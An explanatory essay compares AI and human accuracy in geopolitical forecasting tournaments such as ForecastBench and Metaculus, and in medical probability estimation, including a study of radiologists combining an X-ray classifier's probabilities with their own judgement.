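Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) explains that a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The score of 50 follows from the formula, because a 50% forecast always has a squared error of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5.

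People and AI systems answered different questions, so the organisers also adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, describes the adjustment for market questions. The organisers subtract the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, which means she did better than the market. To return scores to the usual scale, the organisers add the market's average squared error over all resolved questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026.

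### The July 2026 result

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

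The institute tested the assumption that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they claim a real difference. According to Dominus, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. A test with so few questions could easily miss a modest difference, so these results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

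On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because they mostly require looking up figures and calculating base rates. The institute gives more weight to market questions, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also scored higher than the superforecasters on those, with 76.6 to their 75.6 in August.

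The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each made one set of forecasts. Comparing these scores with AI forecasts made two years later on other questions depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute says becomes less reliable with time. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by the start of December.

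The comparison favours the humans in one respect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update, objected that it compared single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The median usually beats most of the group's members because their individual errors partly cancel. An AI system that equals the median is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone, although the leading systems also combine several forecasts.

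### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by recruiting people again each season. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers some of the same questions as the AI entrants ("bots"). Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. It forms the bot team from the ten bots with the best results on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions does not affect which bots are chosen. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

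The head-to-head score on such a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave an event a 70% chance, the bots gave it 57%, and it happened, the bots would score about −20. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
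| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The bots lost for two years, and Metaculus saw no clear trend in their results up to the middle of 2025. Most of the gap then closed within a year. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer result in December. The summer p-value was 0.935, so the data are no evidence that either team was better. But they are also consistent with a lead of about six points for either side. This margin is implied by the p-value and is the source of the last interval in the table.

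In the spring comparison, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that there were too few questions of each type for firm conclusions.

Individual Pros still have an edge. In a summer ranking of all individuals, they took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the team does not help much. A team of all 274 bots had an average score of −12.08, as enough weak forecasters can make a median forecast worse.

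In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In the previous cup, people had taken the top two places and an AI system had come third. The cup is a seasonal contest, open to anyone, with questions such as whether a US state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison, partly because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a blog post written before that win, also says that a cup has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part.

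### How much of the score comes from the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price, which is already a forecast by many people with money or reputation at stake. An entrant can score well on market questions by copying that price. Dominus used the benchmark's public data to calculate how well copying scores.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. They score 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.93, so the models lost some of the benefit of having the price by changing it.

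These baseline models lack the tools that tournament entrants can use. In a similar test, Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the wording of questions from the betting site Polymarket. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on recent events, while stating the overall base rate for every question would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions were no better than older ones, and one was slightly worse. Both tests show that a language model without search or current information forecasts poorly, however recent the model is. They don't show that AI lacks judgement, because a superforecaster who had seen no news for a year would also struggle to predict next month's events.

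The better-equipped entrants also have trouble beating the market price. Dominus compared 527 entries with it and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the false positives expected from so many tests. The two closest were Cassi's system, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. Other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so the uncorrected figures are still some evidence that they beat the price.

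The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the superforecasters and the software performed about equally on market questions when both had a good forecast to start from, and both improved it a little. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than they would have by copying the market price, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points more.

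Dominus notes that close agreement with the market price does not prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market. Dominus disputes the way other people repeat the institute's claim of parity, but not the claim itself. The author is anonymous and published on a forum, but the code and data are public, so anyone can check the figures.

The analysis also found that published scores from different months are not comparable. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market, which increased the average error in the formula and lowered everyone's score.

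Someone choosing a decision-support tool needs to know how well the best systems forecast market questions without seeing the market price, but outside entrants to ForecastBench do not publish this figure. A minister who asks whether a particular army will cross a particular border may find no market on the question, so a high ForecastBench score is little guide to the accuracy of the answer he will get. The Metaculus team results are better evidence for this purpose because the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, though some bots may have found prices for similar questions elsewhere.

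### What Good Judgment objects to

Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters. A set of these can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Good Judgment therefore has a strong commercial reason to dispute claims that AI forecasts as well as skilled humans, but several of its objections are sound.

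Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compares improving machines with two-year-old results from people who worked largely alone. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and in earlier trials teams were more accurate than individuals. About eight people answered each question for ForecastBench, whereas even a small commercial order gets at least 16. These differences are a good reason to doubt that the 2024 scores show the best that people can do. A buyer still has to decide whether a somewhat better human forecast is worth a thousand times the price.

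The company also says that many market questions are dataset questions. Its examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can look up the relevant statistics, so performance on these questions is weak evidence of whether AI can judge a new kind of crisis.

Good Judgment's evidence that AI depends on market prices is mixed. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and repeated the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. But traders study these decisions intensely, which leaves little room to improve on the price. Good Judgment says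 that its superforecasters did improve on it. In September 2025, for instance, they put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but a 100% forecast leaves no room for surprise, and a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064.

FutureSearch bets real money where its software disagrees with the market, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. This is some evidence that the software can beat the market, but the record is too short to rule out luck.

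In July, the company could still point out that Metaculus had reported large wins for its Pros in every season. That was no longer true six weeks later, when the spring result came out.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

A decision-maker usually needs more than one probability. Suppose the minister from the previous section, whose threshold for evacuating embassy families is 25%, asks an AI system for the chance of an attack this month and gets 27%. On the same day, his deputy asks the same system for the chance of no attack and gets 85%, which implies a 15% chance of an attack. The minister would evacuate the families, but his deputy would not.

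In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how often the probabilities given by a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, were logically inconsistent. They used another model to write related questions for each question in ForecastBench. Some were about the opposite event. Others covered all the possible outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. The rest formed chains in which one event implies the next. For example, a candidate's chance of winning by at least 5% cannot exceed her chance of winning by at least 1%.

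The forecaster answered each question separately and often broke these rules. The mean squared error for pairs of opposites was 0.047, so the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The error was larger for longer lists of outcomes.

Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. For example, assigning 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite would make every pair consistent. Yuan and colleagues tried moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the numbers also removed the contradictions, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

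Their own method trains a smaller model to read all the related forecasts together with the reasoning behind them. This lets it use, for example, a poll that the search for one question found and the search for another missed. On questions from May to July 2026, the method reduced the violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so part of the benefit probably comes from having more forecasts to combine.

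The method handles only those three relationships, and someone has to specify which questions are related. It was also tested on a model about a year old. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that AI agents now understand that probabilities add to 100% but sometimes apply probability incorrectly. A system can still break this rule because it answers the second of two related questions without access to its first answer.

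Human forecasters also give contradictory probabilities. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and another estimated the chance of a break for any reason. The first group gave higher probabilities, even though the second group's question covered every case in the first. Whether the forecaster is a person or an AI, it is therefore risky to act on a single answer when rewording the question could change it.

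### Questions that the tournaments leave out

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author talked to the institute's staff. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is working on a better test.

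Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a decision. Imagine that warning signs are present in 20% of crises. When they are present, governments evacuate their embassies 80% of the time and an attack follows 50% of the time. When they are absent, the figures are 5% and 2%. Suppose also that evacuating has no effect on the chance of an attack. An attack still follows about 40% of evacuations and 4% of decisions to stay, because the same warning signs precede both evacuations and attacks. A minister who read these two numbers as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that evacuating an embassy makes an attack more likely.

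Comparing cases that have the same warning signs removes the difference. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is too many for people but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Real-world outcomes cannot show whether the list of factors is complete, because nobody sees what would have happened after the other decision. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the computer game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times.

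Long-range forecasts are hard to test because few of their outcomes are known yet. ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, but most of the questions resolved so far had short horizons, and a Metaculus Cup lasts four months. There is also little data on how accurate people are over long periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about long-term dangers, including human extinction. By mid-2025, their accuracy could be checked on only 38 short-term questions, on which superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but no one has the data to show this.

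Rare events pose a similar problem. If one system puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, rejecting the first figure at the usual 5% level takes about 300 comparable cases without a disaster, and rejecting the second takes about 3,000. Tournament questions do not help much with such small probabilities. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but forecasting 1% instead of 0.1% for an event that does not happen changes the Brier score by only 0.0001.

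Some questions never resolve. If a government evacuates its embassy and no attack comes, nobody can check whether a 27% forecast of an attack was too high, and an investigator may never learn whether a report of abuse was true. People can compare the reasoning instead. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities on political questions from experts, a forecasting crowd and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. But a bad forecast can come with a persuasive explanation, which many people will find hard to ignore.

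Tournaments also give forecasters the questions, so they do not test the ability to write them. In trials by Good Judgment, AI systems asked to write forecasting questions assumed that nonexistent data existed, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and missed the political context that made a question worth asking. A tool that is excellent at answering questions may therefore still depend on someone else to find the important ones. The company did not publish figures, and these weaknesses may not last, since models have improved since April.

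### What remains of the argument from theory

The claim about forecasting fitted the Metaculus results until the middle of 2025, but in 2026 it stopped fitting them for questions that resolve within a few months and have plenty of public information. Many of these questions were about single events with no obvious reference class, and people who specialise in judging such events no longer had a clear lead over AI. Telling the Future suggests that much of what forecasters call judgement was a substitute for research they had no time to do. For example, Preseen's software read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This explanation is plausible, although its author has a stake in Preseen's success, and Meehl's reviews supported a similar conclusion decades earlier.

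Forecasts about AI itself are the best counterexample. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. People who reasoned from the theory that more computing power predictably produces more capable models did better than those who started from a base rate and adjusted it slightly. Felin and Holweg could fairly cite this as support. However, human superforecasters made the same mistake as the AI forecasters, so the difference was in the method used, not in whether the forecaster was a person or software. The many wrong forecasts may also reflect a single error, because anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong on every question that depends on it.

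Felin and Holweg say that AI lacks the forward-looking capacity needed for discovery. Forecasting scores provide no evidence either way, since no tournament requires its entrants to run an experiment or look for evidence that nobody has collected. In the Abbottabad case, a good AI forecaster with the CIA's file might well have given as sound a probability as the president's advisers did. But the file existed because analysts had a theory that a courier would lead them to bin Laden, and operatives had acted on it. A government that replaced its analysts because of forecasting scores would be relying on AI's untested ability to form such theories and find new evidence.

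## Medical diagnosis with an AI's probability in hand

Unlike a tournament forecaster, a doctor who is unsure can often order a test. Medicine also has a long record of how common diseases are and how often tests give wrong results. But to turn a test result into a probability of disease, someone must judge how likely the disease was before the test. Researchers have studied how well clinicians and language models make that judgement, and what radiologists do when they also see a probability from an AI.

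### The same result for two patients

Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and for 15% of people who do not. A positive result is six times as probable in someone with the disease, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Doctors call the prior the pre-test probability. If it is 10%, Bayes' rule turns odds of 1 to 9 into 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. If it is 30%, odds of 3 to 7 become 18 to 7, or 72%.

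If a treatment is worth its risks only when the probability of disease is above 50%, the doctor should treat the patient who started at 30% but not the one who started at 10%, even though their laboratory reports are identical. A negative result would have lowered their probabilities to about 5% and 1%.

Researchers can measure how often a test is right in people with and without a disease, and these rates are roughly the same in every clinic. The pre-test probability depends on the patient's age, symptoms and history, and on which infections are going round. Published studies sometimes give a rate for similar patients, but the clinician still has to decide which patients count as similar, as the hospital did with Anna.

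### How clinicians estimate these numbers

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, just over half of whom were doctors still in training. Participants read about four patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

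One patient was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and worsening shortness of breath. According to research, such a patient has a 25–42% chance of pneumonia before an X-ray, but the clinicians' median estimate was 80%. A clear X-ray should lower the probability to 10–19%. The clinicians' median fell only to 50%, and 72.5% of them would still have prescribed antibiotics.

Morgan and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratio that each clinician had implicitly used, by dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it. For an X-ray showing pneumonia, the median was 4.8, while the evidence supports 2.6. This error contributed less to the final overestimate than the clinicians' starting estimates did. A clinician who started at 80% and used the correct ratio would have ended at 91%, close to the clinicians' median of 95% and far above the correct range of 46–65%.

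For the exercise stress test, which looks for poor blood supply to the heart, the clinicians also badly misjudged how much a positive result should change the probability. Their median estimate for a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain rose from 10% to 70% after a positive result, which implies a likelihood ratio of 21. The evidence supports a ratio of only 2 to 2.7, which would have raised the estimate to about 20%. For mammograms, they misjudged negative results. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% before the test and still 5% after a negative result, which should have cut the odds to a quarter of their earlier value or less.

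A fifth question included all the numbers needed to answer it. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be one true case and about 50 false alarms, so the answer is about 2%. The clinicians' median answer was 95%, which would be right only if nearly half of the people tested had the disease.

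An overestimate does not always lead to the wrong treatment. If the chance of pneumonia is 15%, antibiotics make sense as long as missing a case is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary course. Many of the clinicians worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker than those in published studies. This could explain some of the high estimates, but it is unlikely to explain an estimate of 5% for breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors, when the evidence supports 0.2–0.3%.

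Survey participants also had to state numbers they may never use at work. One said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says that medical students may learn about test accuracy but get little training in using it with patients.

### GPT-4 and later models on the same cases

In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, the five questions (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). They asked each question 100 times because the model's answers varied. The table shows the median estimates.

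| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| after a negative result | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| after a positive result | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| after a negative result | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before the test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
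| after a positive result | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| after a negative result | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| after a positive result | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| after a negative result | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Invented disease, after a positive result | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| after a negative result | 0% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' for every estimate before a test and after a negative result, partly because its answers were more consistent. Before the urine test, GPT-4's median was further from the truth than the clinicians' median, but the clinicians' answers were so scattered that their average error was 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-4.

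After positive results, GPT-4 was clearly better than the clinicians only for breast cancer and the invented disease. Its errors were about as large as theirs for pneumonia and the stress test, and larger for the urinary infection. In that case, a man had bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, so he probably had no infection to treat. The question described this as a possible infection. Some clinicians noticed the problem, but GPT-4 seems to have accepted the description.

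The stress test shows GPT-4's error most clearly. GPT-4 put the probability of disease at 3% before the test, which was within the correct range, and at 69% after a positive result. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, more than three times the clinicians' 21 and far above the correct figure. Yet GPT-4 answered the question about the invented disease almost perfectly, so it could apply Bayes' rule when the question gave the test's accuracy, but it greatly overestimated how much a real test result means. Rodman and colleagues do not know why it did worse after positive results.

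GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on the same cases. Its probability estimates were about as accurate as GPT-4's, except on the stress test, where they were closer to the evidence. It improved much more at other kinds of medical reasoning. On five cases about managing a patient's care, its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4.

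There seem to be no published results for later models on these five cases. New results would be hard to interpret, because the answers have been in print since 2021 and a model could have learned them in training.

The best-known result from 2026 measures a different skill, listing possible diagnoses. In a study published in *Science* in April, Brodeur and colleagues also gave a related model, o1, the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked it for such a list. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model identified the correct diagnosis or one close to it for 67.1% of 76 patients on arrival, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the task was to offer a second opinion,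 not to make decisions as events unfolded. A list of diagnoses also doesn't show whether the right one has a probability of 5% or 60%, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

These studies tested clinicians and models separately. In practice, a clinician often sees an AI's probability and has to combine it with her own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how professional radiologists do this.

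The experiment included 227 radiologists. Most were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 came from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

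The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It produces a probability for each abnormality from the image alone. In the four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

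Of the radiologists, 159 saw different patients in each condition. The other 68 examined the same patients with and without the AI's help, so the researchers could see how each estimate changed. Among these 68, the Vietnamese radiologists waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, to make them less likely to remember the AI's earlier answer. The other 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and later with it.

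Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The researchers averaged the specialists' probabilities and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. The panel could be wrong about some patients, but the main results were similar when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

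One way to measure accuracy is to ask how often a patient with an abnormality is given a higher probability of having it than a patient without it. The AI scored 85% on this measure, and 78% of the radiologists scored lower. The best statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's would have scored 88%.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4%.

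The average effect combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Seeing the AI's probability for an abnormality made the radiologists more accurate when that probability was below 20%, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure themselves and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. More information would not make a person who used it perfectly less accurate, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's opinion with their own badly.

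### Giving the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined their own opinion with the AI's, using a formula that allows for imperfect use of Bayes' rule. With the estimates filled in, it is

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

Both exponents would be 1 for someone who followed Bayes' rule. The radiologists' exponent for their own opinion was close to 1, but their exponent for the AI's evidence was 0.26, so they gave that evidence much less weight than Bayes' rule would. If the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 10, the radiologists treated it as if the ratio were about 1.8.

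Giving the AI's evidence too little weight wastes good advice, but it cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse. Suppose a radiologist's odds are 1 to 4 and the AI's evidence should raise them to 2 to 1. If she underweights that evidence, she may stop at 1 to 3 or 1 to 1. She still moves toward 2 to 1 and never past it, so if her decision changes, it changes to the one the full evidence supports.

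### Counting one X-ray finding twice

The radiologist and the AI assess the same image. If both base their assessments on the same cloudy patch, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than two independent observations would be.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone examines the X-ray. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch with a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises her estimate to 40%. The AI then reports a positive finding, which on its own also has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the AI is responding only to the patch she has already seen, its report adds no new evidence and she should stay at 40%. She would reach 80% if she treated the report as independent and multiplied her odds by 6 again.

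The radiologists in the experiment made this mistake while also giving the AI too little weight. Under the formula, the radiologist in this example would go from 40% to about 53%. That is too high if the AI has only repeated her observation, and too low if the AI has detected something she missed and its likelihood ratio really is 6, in which case she should go to 80%. She makes the same adjustment in both cases because she does not consider how much of the AI's evidence she already has. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the error when the AI has found something new and increase it when it has not.

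Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that figure has a likelihood ratio of almost 4, so it should raise concern. But the radiologist has already seen something suspicious in the image and put the probability at 60%. Suppose also that, among patients who look this suspicious to her, the AI gives a figure near 30% to one in ten of those with the abnormality and one in five of those without it. The AI's figure then has a likelihood ratio of one half for this patient and should lower the radiologist's estimate to 43%, but under the formula she would raise it to about 67%.

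These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the experiment. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates were higher on average with the AI than without it, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues used the data to sort the readings by how the radiologists' mistaken treatment of the AI's evidence should affect them:

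| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not too strong | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost nothing, which is why the average gain disappeared.

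The evidence for double counting is indirect, because nobody can see what a radiologist noticed in an image. The researchers had to assume that the probabilities she gave without the AI captured everything she had noticed that the AI could also detect, and they had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Still, the model with double counting fitted the data much better than models without it, and only that model reproduced the harm from uncertain AI predictions. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, so the results do not fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of lawsuits makes radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them.

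*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight, so this error is not limited to radiologists.

The AI's effect varied among radiologists, and 48% became more accurate with it. The economist Daniel Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined who benefited, using 15 findings instead of two. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. These figures are high partly because the longer list includes findings, such as shoulder fractures, that most patients clearly do not have. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, perhaps because they knew better when they needed help. This link with calibration was modest, and it was not statistically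 significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

### Whether the AI should decide alone

If the AI is better than 78% of radiologists and radiologists use its advice badly, hospitals might do better to use the AI alone. The main objection is that CheXpert uses only the X-ray. A cloudy patch could be pus, fluid or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one cancer becomes a more serious possibility. In the experiment, radiologists who saw the patient's history made better estimates.

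The benefit was small, though. A 4% reduction in error is about one percentage point, and even without the histories, the AI was more accurate than most radiologists. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the AI, because the specialists on the panel had seen the histories. The AI's lack of histories is therefore not enough reason to have people read every X-ray.

The AI's advantage varied from case to case, which is a better reason to keep radiologists. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists were, even those who had seen its prediction. Radiologists working without the AI did better when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases a hospital should send to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI's help, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing.

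Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on the cost of missing an abnormality. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100, which is implausibly low for a missed pneumonia or cancer. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should handle about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing cases to maximize accuracy would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything, and would save $4.90 per case in radiologists' time. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, they should decide many more cases with the AI's help.

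This plan treats one abnormality at a time, but an X-ray can show several. The AI might give a high probability that a patient's heart is normal but a middling one that the lungs are, so a radiologist would still have to look at the image. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases.

The argument that an AI lacks the patient's history is also weaker for newer systems. CheXpert's developers left histories out partly because private details would have had to be removed by hand, and language models can now read such records. In the Boston study, the model had only the electronic health records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). That model worked only with text, so the study does not show how well a system would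 do with both the history and the X-ray. A clinician may also notice something at the bedside that nobody has written down.

### Evidence from hospitals and from language models

The radiologists in the experiment had little time to learn how far to trust the AI, as they only read about its accuracy and saw fifty examples of its output before starting. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

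Experience may therefore reduce the tendency to give an AI too little weight. But the study measured radiologists' agreement with the AI and did not ask them for probabilities. They may have learned when the AI was right, or become used to accepting its findings. Patient deaths did not change, which is some reassurance that the growing agreement did no serious harm. The unchanged death rate is weak evidence about accuracy, though, because many other things affect whether a patient survives.

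Trials of doctors using language models have mostly graded written reasoning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial, found that physicians with access to a language model did not reason significantly better than physicians with the usual reference material. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Brodeur and colleagues reused the trial's cases and report median scores of 74% for physicians with the usual resources, 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of physicians was somewhat larger in their comparison on managing patients' care, at 34% with the usual resources and 41% with GPT-4.

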